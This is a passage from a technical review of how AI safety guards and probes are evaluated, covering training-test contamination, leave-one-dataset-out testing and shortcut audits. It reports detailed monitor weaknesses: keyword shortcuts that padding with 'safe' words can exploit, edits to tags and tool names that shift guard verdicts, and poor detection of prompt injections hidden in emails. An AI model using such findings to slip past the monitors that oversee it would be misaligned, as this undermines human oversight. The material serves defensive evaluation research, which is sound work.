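where G is the set of n-grams in a text. Take the test prompt "How do I open my neighbour's safe without the code", and suppose the training data has the same sentence with "landlord's" instead of "neighbour's". The prompt has eight 3-grams, and five of them avoid the changed word, so containment is 62.5 per cent. It has three 8-grams, all of which include the changed word, so containment is zero. It is too short to have any 13-grams.

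The choice of n-gram length, n, can determine the result. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) compared a guard's training data with two tests of AI agents for seven values of n between 1 and 13. Short n-grams overlapped noticeably, mostly because they consist of common words, but there was no overlap at n = 10 or n = 13. This rules out long copied passages but not light rewording. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search for matching 8-grams in the training data of a family of language models and states that the search cannot find paraphrased or translated test items.

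MinHash is fast enough to compare millions of texts. It estimates Jaccard similarity, which is the number of n-grams that two texts share divided by the number that occur in either. A hash function gives every n-gram a random-looking number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each text. The smallest number overall is equally likely to belong to any n-gram in the two texts, so the probability that the two minimums match equals the Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with many hash functions and uses the fraction of matches as its estimate. With 128 functions and a true similarity of 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.035.

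Jaccard similarity can miss a test prompt inside a long jailbreak template. If the prompt has 50 n-grams and the template adds 450 others, containment is 100 per cent but Jaccard similarity is only 0.1.

Embedding similarity compares the meaning of texts instead of their wording. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match, with 1 as the maximum. *TAP* (2026) describes a training corpus of 2,851 harmful prompts, about 2,000 of them paraphrases by a language model. Comparing the first 60 characters of each prompt revealed no matches between the corpus and the 144 held-out test prompts. Comparing embeddings revealed near-duplicates of four test prompts, two with similarities above 0.90 and two with similarities between 0.80 and 0.90.

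### Setting the threshold

A builder can set a threshold by planting known copies in the training data and checking which ones the method finds. When Oblakov and colleagues planted test items, the unaltered copies had a containment of 100 per cent, and copies with a fifth of the text cut off had at least 70 per cent. With a threshold of 70 per cent, the method would therefore find both. A builder who also wants to detect paraphrases would need to plant some of those too.

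Lowering the threshold finds more overlap but also removes useful data. An early rule based on sequences of four characters would have removed 92 to 96 per cent of the candidate rows for this guard. A later rule removed too many of the harmless Russian prompts that the team had matched to harmful ones by topic. Losing those prompts could have led the guard to flag prompts for their topic alone.

Thresholds for embedding similarity are hard to interpret because a harmful request and a harmless question on the same subject can have similar embeddings. *ToolSafe* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, treats any similarity below 0.9 as no leakage, and calls this strict because earlier work often counted only a similarity of 1.0. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues checked pairs of programming problems and found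 that 60 to 85 per cent of those with similarities above 0.8 were duplicates. A threshold of 0.9 would miss some of these duplicates, while one of 0.8 would flag many pairs that are not duplicates. Similarities also depend on the embedding model, so a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

Using embeddings only to shortlist pairs avoids some of this difficulty. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes NVIDIA's method, which shortlists training samples with two search signals and then uses a language model to classify each as a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or merely similar in style. The 20,671 samples it removed made up only about 0.09 per cent of the data but matched 6 per cent of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

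### The HiveTraceGuard-Pro audit

Oblakov and colleagues published an unusually detailed audit of their guard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro. While assembling the training data, they compared candidate rows with four test sets, including Aegis-2.0, and removed matches. After training, they scanned all 736,803 texts in the corpus against nearly every test they had used. The table shows the four tests with notable overlap and how the guard scored when they left out the overlapping items.

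| Test | Items that overlap | Effect of removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injection | 27.1% | Recall of 0.999 changes by less than 0.001 |
| Aegis-2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 moves from 0.8229 to 0.8230 without exact matches |
| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Recall falls from 0.806 to 0.784 |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 changes by no more than 0.017 |

Prompt injections are attempts to override a system's instructions. The team had tried to keep four sets out of the training data. The Russian set was not among them, and its source had supplied some of that data. But 176 of the 1,964 test prompts in Aegis-2.0, which was one of the four, still appeared word for word in the corpus, not counting matches without real content.

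The removal rules probably explain much of the remaining overlap. Some stages dropped every row with more than 50 per cent overlap. The stage that supplied most of the corpus dropped only exact copies of at least 40 characters and flagged near-copies for later review. "Decontaminated" can therefore describe very different amounts of cleaning, so an auditor should ask for the removal rule and a scan of the finished corpus.

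The changes in score are small. The drop on S-Eval is the largest in eleven rescoring tests, and a few scores improved. For Aegis-2.0, the team also applied a much stricter cut, removing all 394 prompts with at least 50 per cent containment, and F1 fell only to 0.809. This is fair evidence that the guard did not get most of its Aegis-2.0 score by remembering individual prompts, but it does not prove that the score is independent of the training data.

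One reason is arithmetic. If a share q of the harmful test items overlap, and the guard's recall is R_o on these and R_c on the rest, then removing them changes recall by

$$R - R_c = q\,(R_o - R_c)$$

which is small whenever q is small. All the overlap in S-Eval was in one category of jailbreaks, whose templates occur word for word in the training data. The guard caught 99.6 per cent of that category and 78.4 per cent of the rest, a gap of 21 percentage points, but the category makes up only a tenth of the test, so removing it lowers recall by about 2 points. The gap does not prove memorisation either, because these jailbreaks may simply be easy to recognise.

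A score near the maximum also has little room to change. The guard missed only 4 of the 4,417 Russian prompt injections, so recall stays close to 100 per cent whichever items the team removes. Oblakov and colleagues say that this stability is not conclusive.

The items that remain may overlap in ways the scan could not detect. The English and Russian prompt-injection tests are translations of the same original items, and the guard had been trained on many of these attacks in Russian. The scan compared words only within one language, so it found an overlap of only 0.07 per cent for the English test. It also could not detect items that the team had disguised for training, for example by writing Russian words in Latin letters.

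### Duplicates in meaning

Rescoring without certain test items does not undo what the monitor learned from them. Spiesberger and colleagues studied this problem using semantic duplicates. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item, even if the wording is very different.

The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for duplicates of programming problems from two sets, MBPP and CodeForces. They found at least one duplicate of every MBPP problem and of 76 per cent of the CodeForces problems. Standard filters would have removed very few of these duplicates.

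| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching passages of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Matching 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| MinHash at 0.8 with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All the filters they tried, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

To measure the effect of duplicates, researchers trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test, with worked answers from a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66.0 per cent to 87.9 per cent on the copied half and to 87.3 per cent on the other half. Training on semantic duplicates of the same half had much the same effect. An auditor who removed the copied items and scored the model again would have seen accuracy fall by about 0.3 points, although the training had raised it by about 21 points.

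The gain could reflect better general reasoning. Accuracy on a related test did not improve, but this is weak evidence against that explanation because the model scored close to chance on that test. Training on non-duplicate items with similar embeddings barely helped, which suggests that shared subject matter alone was not enough. The result also varied between benchmarks. Training on exact copies of half of MBPP raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half but by only 2.4 on the other, so rescoring would have revealed most of that effect.

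These experiments used programming and reasoning tests, and monitors may behave differently. A monitor also needs to recognise the same harm in new words, so a semantic duplicate in a safety test is not always a flaw. For example, it is useful if a monitor trained on one request for a fake invoice catches a reworded version. But the test then measures whether the monitor can handle rewording, and a builder should not present the result as evidence that it can detect unfamiliar kinds of fraud.

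Retraining a model without the overlapping data is a stronger check than rescoring it without the overlapping test items. For language models, *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes removing test items that shared a 13-gram with the training corpus, and separately training a model on data with no such overlap. *StepGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to a guard for AI agents. Its training data resembled the tests mainly in the descriptions of the tools available to the agent. Similarity scores could not show whether this resemblance had helped the guard, so the researchers also evaluated a filtered version, which did not do systematically worse. Retraining still depends on the filter, because any overlap it misses remains in the training data.

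### Comparing public and new prompts

Outsiders often cannot search a guard's training data because the developer has not published it. They can instead compare the guard's performance on public prompts with its performance on new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards and found much lower detection on newly written prompts than on public ones. One guard's accuracy fell from 91.0 to 33.8 per cent.

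Memorising the public prompts could produce this gap, but so could differences between the two sets. Many of the public prompts were blatant requests or well-known jailbreaks, and the public set also included ordinary harmless conversations. Most of the new prompts were requests framed as business or research. One was a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many policies would allow. A guard that had never seen the public prompts might therefore still do worse on the new ones.

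A fairer comparison needs new prompts that match the public ones in harm, directness and style. A benchmark builder could write all the prompts together, publish a random half and keep the other half private. If guards trained after publication did better on the public half, differences in difficulty would be an unlikely explanation. The gap could still understate the effect of training on the public half, because that training can also raise scores on the private half, as it did for MuSR.

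## Testing on datasets the monitor has not seen

A random split is an unfair test even when the training and test sets do not overlap. If a builder pools several datasets and divides the pool at random, the two sets contain different items from the same sources. The monitor can learn what each source looks like and which label its items usually have, then use this to predict labels in the test set.

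This shortcut is easiest to learn when a dataset is all harmful or all harmless. Suppose a builder pools 5,000 harmless office emails from one dataset with 5,000 jailbreaks from another. A monitor that passes anything with a subject line and flags everything else will get every held-out test item right. In use, it would flag ordinary questions and pass any harmful request inside an email.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one harmless and one harmful dataset at a time. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on a random fifth of the same data, but they caught only 0 to 30.5 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, which was new to them. A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the random splits. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026)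 similarly reports an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 for a word-count classifier on in-distribution data. A near-perfect in-distribution score is therefore weak evidence that a monitor recognises harm. However, most monitors are trained on more than one harmful dataset, so the HarmBench result is close to the worst case.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A leave-one-dataset-out test removes the shared source. The builder sets one dataset aside, trains the monitor on all the others and tests it on the missing one. The builder then puts that dataset back, sets aside the next and trains again from the beginning, until every dataset has served as the test set once. With datasets D_1 to D_K, the score for dataset i is

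$$S_i = M\left(f_{-i},\, D_i\right)$$

where f_{−i} is a monitor trained on every dataset except D_i, and M is the measure of performance. M can be recall if the dataset is all harmful, or the false positive rate if it is all harmless. AUC needs both kinds of item. The builder must also choose the threshold and other settings without using D_i, or the test no longer shows how the monitor handles an unfamiliar source.

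The procedure produces one score for each of K monitors. If the builder then trains a final monitor on all the data, the scores indicate how well the training method works on data from a new source, but they do not directly measure the final monitor's performance.

A builder can leave out other things besides datasets, and each choice measures something different.

| Left out of training | What the test measures | What else the builder must leave out |
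|---|---|---|
| A dataset | Detection in data that another team collected | Datasets that reuse its prompts |
| A harm category | Detection of a harm with no labelled examples | Examples of that harm filed under other categories |
| A domain, such as email or finance | Detection in a new setting or format | Items from that domain in mixed datasets |
| A language | Detection in a language with no labelled examples | Translations of the test items |
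| A later period | Detection of harms that appear after training | Anything written after the cut-off date |

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared leaving single datasets out of training with leaving out whole categories of attack. A probe caught 71.1 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when the two were left out one at a time, but 44.6 per cent when both were left out, which removed the whole category of direct harmful requests. Training on one of the two evidently helps a probe with the other. For jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in documents, leaving out the whole category lowered the detection rate by at most one percentage point. A leave-one-dataset-out score can therefore overstate how well a monitor would detect a new harm, but only if similar data stays in the training set.

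Testing a monitor on data from a later period shows whether it goes out of date. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month collection of prompts from 2023. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent. Retraining the detector each week on its own labels, with no new human labels, kept this share very low. But the researchers warn that this works only when attacks change gradually, because a detector cannot correctly label an attack it fails to recognise.

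A probe can score much higher on a held-out part of its training dataset than on a different dataset. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. The probes reached AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 across four models when tested on a type of prompt left out of training, but 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench, a dataset by other authors. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so a different standard of harm may explain some of the drop.

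### A probe tested on 18 datasets

Fomin's main experiment used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47 per cent of them harmful. The datasets covered direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract secret information, and harmless material such as emails and everyday instructions. The monitor was a linear probe, which adds up a model's activations with learned weights. It used the activations at the end of the user's message.

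For comparison, Fomin used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the pool at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. With Llama-3.1-8B as the monitored model, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets, a gap of 0.084. The gap was 0.080 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.154 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.165 for Qwen-3.5-2B. All four models scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, so those scores did not show which would do worst on new data.

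Six of the datasets have official test sets, which made it possible to compare accuracy on new items from a source included in training with accuracy when that whole source was left out.

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy on official test set | Accuracy when left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
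| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, and Deepset's official test set has only 116 items, so the small gaps are uncertain. The largest gap is for Jayavibhav, which is about half harmful and half harmless, so datasets with only one label do not fully explain the gaps. Across five mixed datasets, the gap in accuracy between cross-validation and the held-out test averaged 12.5 points.

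Among the harmful datasets, the probe did worst on HarmBench, where it caught 42.8 per cent of the requests. It caught 55.8 per cent of a set of multilingual jailbreaks. On BIPIA, which consists mostly of malicious instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, its accuracy was 63.1 per cent. Yet it caught 98.9 per cent of InjecAgent, where the malicious instructions are in the results an agent gets from its tools.

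AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, but the probe caught 90.8 per cent of those in AdvBench and less than half of those in HarmBench. An auditor who tested only on AdvBench would have concluded that the probe detected such requests well. A difference in policy may explain some of the misses, but even if the probe missed all 100 of HarmBench's copyright requests, it caught only 57 per cent of the other 300. Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4 per cent of the requests in the two datasets combined, so a monitor can detect them, although it may have seen similar requests in training.

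The results also depended on which model the probe monitored and where it read the activations. Recall on InjecAgent was 98.9 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B and zero with Qwen-3.5-2B. Reading Llama's activations a few tokens later raised recall on HarmBench to 65.0 per cent, but lowered recall on LLMail, a set of malicious instructions in emails, from 71.4 to 29.1 per cent. A builder who chooses the setting with the best overall score may therefore end up with a monitor that misses more of one kind of harm.

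### Recognising the source instead of the harm

To find out whether the probe could have been recognising datasets, Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset each item came from. Using features from a sparse autoencoder, it was right 96.6 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for random guessing among 18 datasets. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses activations as a large number of features, few of them active at once, each ideally representing one concept. On the raw activations that the main probe used, accuracy was 89.1 per cent.

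The label counts imply that a monitor given only each item's dataset could be right about 90 per cent of the time by always choosing the most common label in that dataset. The high accuracy of the source classifier shows that information about the source was available, but not that the harm probe used it. A monitor also cannot avoid detecting some of this information. If one dataset consists of attempts to extract a password, recognising such attempts also identifies the dataset.

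Fomin therefore looked for features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets. For feature j, the study defines retention as

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

where w_j is the feature's weight in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and w_j^{(−i)} is its weight when dataset i is left out. A retention near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, which applied to 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights. Cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 would have given 7 and 28.

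Removing the 14 features lowered mean AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

The study also tried seven standard remedies, six with Llama-3.1-8B and the last with Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in overall held-out score, in points |
|---|---|
| Train the monitor to hide the source from a second classifier | +0.4 |
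| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the source | −1.75 |
| Weight samples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight samples by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give the attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless samples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Delete 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of these remedies came close to closing the gap. The first was also unstable, with large gains on some datasets and losses on others. Fomin did not try every setting, so a better-tuned version of one remedy might close more of the gap.

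The second remedy, removing the 16 directions, raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference overall. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also helps to identify harm. This overlap may explain why the problem is hard, because a builder who deletes the information about the dataset also loses some of the information about harm.

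Fomin acknowledges several limits. The held-out datasets may resemble each other more than they resemble real traffic, in which case even the lower score is too optimistic. If they differ from real traffic in other ways, the score could be too high or too low. The test also does not measure how well the monitor resists attackers who adapt to it. About 10.5 per cent of the data were exact duplicates across datasets, all harmless, so some supposedly unseen prompts were still in the training data. Without the duplicates, the gap would probably be wider.

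### Later tests with the same procedure

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the procedure with 29 datasets and five kinds of probe. The simplest probe had an AUC of 0.998 on a random split. On held-out datasets that contained both labels, the average AUC ranged from 0.814 to 0.918, depending on the kind of probe. This shows that the drop is not specific to one simple probe, but the two studies share an author and many datasets, so this is not an independent replication.

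The larger collection also revealed high rates of false alarms. When the researchers left APIGen-MT, a harmless dataset of conversations in which an assistant uses tools, out of training, every probe flagged more than 97 per cent of it. On another harmless dataset about tools, the simplest probe flagged 92.7 per cent, while one of the more complex probes flagged 0.5 per cent. Many of the malicious examples in the training data also involved tools, so the probes may have learned to treat that format as a sign of an attack.

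In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) built evaluators that read a message and a guard's verdict, then predict whether the verdict is correct. They did this because some operators cannot read their users' messages for privacy reasons, and so cannot check the verdicts themselves. The researchers evaluated this approach with leave-one-dataset-out testing on 13 datasets.

The best evaluators were prompts for GPT-5.4 that included ten labelled examples from the other datasets. The table compares their accuracy with that of an operator who assumes the guard is always right.

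| Guard | Always trusting the guard | Best GPT-5.4 evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 82.7% |

Despite these averages, the evaluators failed on some datasets. For Qwen3Guard, the GPT-5.4 evaluators did better on only six to eight of the 13 datasets, depending on the prompt, than always trusting the guard would have. GPT-5.4 may also succeed mainly because it judges harm better than the guards do, in which case an operator could use it as the monitor instead. And GPT-5.4 may have seen a public dataset in pretraining even if that dataset was left out of the examples.

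Smaller evaluators that give a probability were poorly calibrated. Even in the best case, their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by about 20 points on average. Their scores were more useful for ranking verdicts. Faulkner and colleagues could cut the guards' error rate from between 33 and 44 per cent to 15 per cent by accepting only the 37.5 to 52 per cent of verdicts with the highest scores. However, they needed the true labels to find these cut-offs, and an operator who cannot read the messages would not have those labels.

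### Monitors that transfer well

Some monitors work on unfamiliar data. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes for cyberattack requests only on data that differed from the training data. Some kinds of test data, including very long prompts and known jailbreaks, had no counterpart in training. Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt, and Google put probes of this kind into use. To achieve this, the researchers had to train on several kinds of data, including conversations with many turns, and redesign the probe so that averaging over a long text would not hide a short harmful passage.

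This is better evidence of transfer than a high score on a random split, but it covers only one kind of harm. The same team controlled both the training and test data, and reports that jailbreaks and long conversations remain difficult.

*StepGuard* trained a guard for AI agents on synthetic records, then tested it on 100 records from an NVIDIA dataset that the researchers had labelled by hand. The guard judged 82 per cent correctly, including 44 of the 50 in which the agent did something unsafe. That is a recall of 88 per cent, but with so few cases the true figure could easily be ten points lower.

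A monitor can also transfer between models without transferring between datasets. Tsatsos trained each probe on a base model, then applied it unchanged to two newer models derived from it. AUC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.027. A builder who updates the monitored model may therefore be able to keep the probe, at least within these model families. But good results after the update are not evidence that the probe will work on a new source of prompts.

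### Grouping datasets and reading the scores

Before running a leave-one-dataset-out test, the builder has to decide what counts as one dataset. Fomin merged Gandalf, which has 114 samples, into Mosscap because both contain attempts to extract a password and use the same system prompt. If Gandalf had been a separate dataset, the probe tested on it would have been trained on similar attempts from Mosscap. But Faulkner and colleagues list BIPIA and "bipia_code" separately. If the two share a source, as their names suggest, the scores on both are probably too high.

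The builder should also leave out datasets together if they share older prompts, as BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF do. A source classifier can help find such groups, since two datasets it often confuses may be too similar to count as separate. Strict grouping produces fewer, larger groups and leaves each monitor with less training data, so results for both strict and loose grouping are worth reporting.

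The builder can summarise the results with a pooled AUC, which ranks the scores from all the held-out datasets in one list. But these scores come from different monitors, whose scales may differ. Suppose one monitor gives the harmful items in one dataset 0.9 and the harmless ones 0.6, while another monitor gives 0.5 and 0.2 on a second dataset. The AUC on each dataset is 1. In the pooled list, the harmful items at 0.5 rank below the harmless ones at 0.6, so the AUC falls to 0.75 if the four groups are the same size.

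One probe that David and colleagues tested had an average AUC of 0.844 across the separate datasets, but an AUC of 0.747 when the datasets were pooled. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that pooling can badly bias AUC. Averaging the separate AUCs avoids this bias, but the average is unreliable for small datasets and has to omit those with only one label.

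Datasets that are all harmful or all harmless add another bias. Leaving out a harmful dataset lowers the share of harmful items in the training data, so the monitor tends to give lower scores when tested on that dataset, where every item is harmful. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes this effect for tests that leave out single items or small groups. Fomin gave harmful and harmless items equal total weight in training, which should remove most of this bias. Pooling could still explain some of the 8.4-point gap, but not all of it, because accuracy also fell on individual datasets.

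A pooled score is useful for quickly comparing two monitors on the same datasets. To find blind spots, the builder should fix one threshold before testing and report recall for each harmful dataset and the false positive rate for each harmless one. Choosing a new threshold for each dataset would hide cases where a threshold that works on one dataset fails on another. When Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the same thresholds caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench.

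Like rare harms, small datasets have little effect on overall accuracy. HarmBench makes up 0.4 per cent of Fomin's samples. The probe missed 57 per cent of the HarmBench requests, and if it had missed all of them, overall accuracy would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points.

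## Checking which cues the monitor relies on

A test on unfamiliar datasets can show that a monitor has learned a shortcut without showing which one. Fomin deleted the features that looked like shortcuts, but the scores barely changed. To find the shortcut, an auditor has to suspect a specific cue, such as a word, a tool's name or the length of a text, and test it directly.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, propose an audit that asks three questions about a suspected cue.

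| Question | Test | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cue predict the labels? | Score a crude rule that uses only the cue | Whether the monitor uses the cue |
| Do the monitor's decisions go with the cue? | Compare how often the monitor flags similar items with and without the cue | Whether something that accompanies the cue explains the difference |
| Does changing only the cue change the decision? | Edit the cue and run the monitor again | Whether the edit also changed the meaning |

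The comparison in the second row is most useful on items where the cue and the label disagree. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, screens cues on these items before making edits. Suppose harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands and harmless ones mostly questions. In the invented dataset, 200 of the 5,000 harmless exchanges start with a command. The monitor flags 40 of these and 210 of the other 4,800, so its false positive rate is 20 per cent for commands and 4.4 per cent for the rest. The overall rate of 5 per cent hides this difference. The commands may also concern riskier subjects, which could explain some of the difference, so the auditor should reword them as questions with the same content and run the monitor again.

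If a monitor always gives the same verdict on the same input, the auditor can simply count how many verdicts the edit changes. Many language models sometimes change their answer when asked again, so the auditor has to run each version several times and estimate

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[P(\text{flag} \mid x_i') - P(\text{flag} \mid x_i)\right]$$

where x_i is an original item and x_i′ is the edited version. A placebo edit, such as a change of spacing, shows how much the verdicts move when nothing relevant has changed.

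### The audit applied to AI agents

Demirkiran and Ernstberger applied the audit to three sets of agent records. One set, AgentDojo-Traj, has 1,220 steps in four domains, and 352 of the steps are unsafe. A crude rule labelled each step according to whether its tool name was usually unsafe in the training data. Its F1 was 0.901 when the training and test data mixed all four domains, but only 0.495 when it was tested on a domain left out of training. Only 211 of the steps used a tool name that also appeared in another domain. The rule labelled all steps with unfamiliar names "safe", so it missed all 209 unsafe steps among them. A guard could therefore score well on the mixed test by learning which tools are risky in those four domains.

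In AgentHarm-Traj, 525 of the 731 steps are unsafe, so labeling every step unsafe gives an F1 of 0.836. TS-Guard, a guard that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, scored only slightly better, at 0.902. Its F1 fell to 0.719 when each interaction counted equally, however many steps it had.

This fall mostly reflects the mix of cases. Harmful interactions average 7.3 steps and harmless ones 1.7, so counting steps gives harmful interactions far more weight. If interactions count equally, only 72 of the 197 are harmful, and labeling everything unsafe would give an F1 of about 0.54. TS-Guard's lead over that rule grows from 0.07 to 0.18, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on unsafe and safe cases, rises slightly from 0.754 to 0.776. Benchmark builders should state what counts as one case and report the F1 from labeling everything unsafe beside every monitor's F1.

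A cue can predict the labels well even if the monitor does not depend on it. In LinuxArena, which contains records of agents working on live software systems, attacks tend to use shorter commands. Ranking 576 records by average command length alone gives an AUC of 0.910. When the researchers compared records with commands of similar length in a related sample, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 still had an AUC of 0.896, against 0.607 for length, so it was evidently responding to more than length.

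### Edits that affected one guard and not others

AgentDojo's attack templates put a tag around text from outside sources. All 352 unsafe steps have this tag in their history, but so do 321 of the 868 safe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to act as a guard, blocked 74.5 per cent of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4 per cent of those without it. For six other guards, the difference was between 3.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

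Safe steps with and without the tag also differ in other ways, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger edited 64 tagged steps, half of them safe. They reworded the tag, replaced the tool names with meaningless codes, or changed only the spacing. The table shows how each edit changed the share of steps that two of the guards blocked.

| Edit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded tag | −8.3 points | 0.0 points |
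| Coded tool names | +11.5 points | +1.0 points |
| Spacing only | −1.6 points | +1.0 points |

A compressed copy of TS-Guard changed its verdict on 3 of the 64 steps with the reworded tag and on 3 of 63 with coded tool names.

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so only its false alarms changed. Its accuracy was 73.4 per cent on the original steps, 81.8 per cent with the reworded tag and 62.0 per cent with coded tool names. The wording of a benchmark can therefore change one guard's score by several points but not another's, which may change their ranking.

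These results are weaker evidence that Haiku relied on a shortcut. Tool names carry real information, and a guard may be right to block a tool it cannot identify. Haiku's response to the reworded tag is harder to justify, because it blocked fewer steps even though the tag marked the text more clearly as coming from an untrusted source. No independent reviewers checked whether the edits preserved the meaning, and the 64 steps were not a random sample.

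### Keywords in guards and probes

Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for keyword shortcuts in guards that read text. They ranked the words in the guards' training data by local mutual information:

$$\text{LMI}(w, y) = p(w, y)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid w)}{p(y)}$$

where w is a word and y is a label. The logarithm makes the same comparison as the word ranking that Wiegand and colleagues used on abusive tweets. Multiplying it by p(w, y), the share of the data in which the word and label occur together, favours common words, which can do more to lower a monitor's loss.

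In WildGuard's training data, the strongest signs of a safe prompt are the question mark and words such as "what" and "how", while harmful prompts tend to be commands. To test whether such patterns matter, researchers gave WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard meaningless lists of words that are common in harmful examples. Both guards generally flagged more lists as the number of these words grew, and they flagged fewer lists of random words. Adding words common in safe examples to harmful prompts made the guards, especially NemoGuard, less likely to flag them. Real users seldom send lists of unconnected words, so the experiment shows that individual words influence the guards but doesn't show how often those words determine the result for a real prompt.

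WildGuard's results on two benchmarks fit the same explanation. Its precision was 98.4 per cent on XSTest, where safe prompts contain many of the words that mark safe training examples, but 39.9 per cent on OR-Bench, where safe prompts contain more of the words that mark harmful ones. Keywords may not explain the whole gap, because OR-Bench's safe prompts were also chosen to sound harmful, and precision depends on how many safe prompts a test contains. The XSTest results also suggest that WildGuard does more than count keywords. Its F1 there was 94.8, even though the harmful and safe prompts contain similar shares of both kinds of keyword.

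The evidence against some probes is stronger. Wang and colleagues report that their near-perfect probes lost 15 to 99 percentage points of accuracy on unfamiliar data. The losses were 56 to 99 points on two sets of harmful requests and 4 to 21 points on a set of harmless ones, so these probes failed mostly by missing harmful requests.

To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their grammar, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 per cent of the new requests as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless requests from two of the datasets, the probes classified 83 to 100 per cent correctly. They had evidently learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets. However, the rephrasing may also have made the requests more like the harmless training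 data, so the higher rate does not show that the probes were responding to meaning.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop in the AUC of probes, from 1.0 to below 0.10, after the researchers removed highly predictive words. Uninformative text would have given an AUC of about 0.5, so the remaining text usually led these probes to rank harmless requests above harmful ones.

Other probes use more than individual words. Tsatsos compared probes with classifiers that saw only the text, and the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on XSTest. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The same probe can therefore appear to detect meaning on one test and appear only somewhat better than a keyword detector on another.

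### Matched harmful and harmless requests

A more demanding test pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, a request to adapt malware for an attack might be paired with a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation. For *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) used language models to write 450 such pairs and reviewed each one by hand. The main test used 70 of them.

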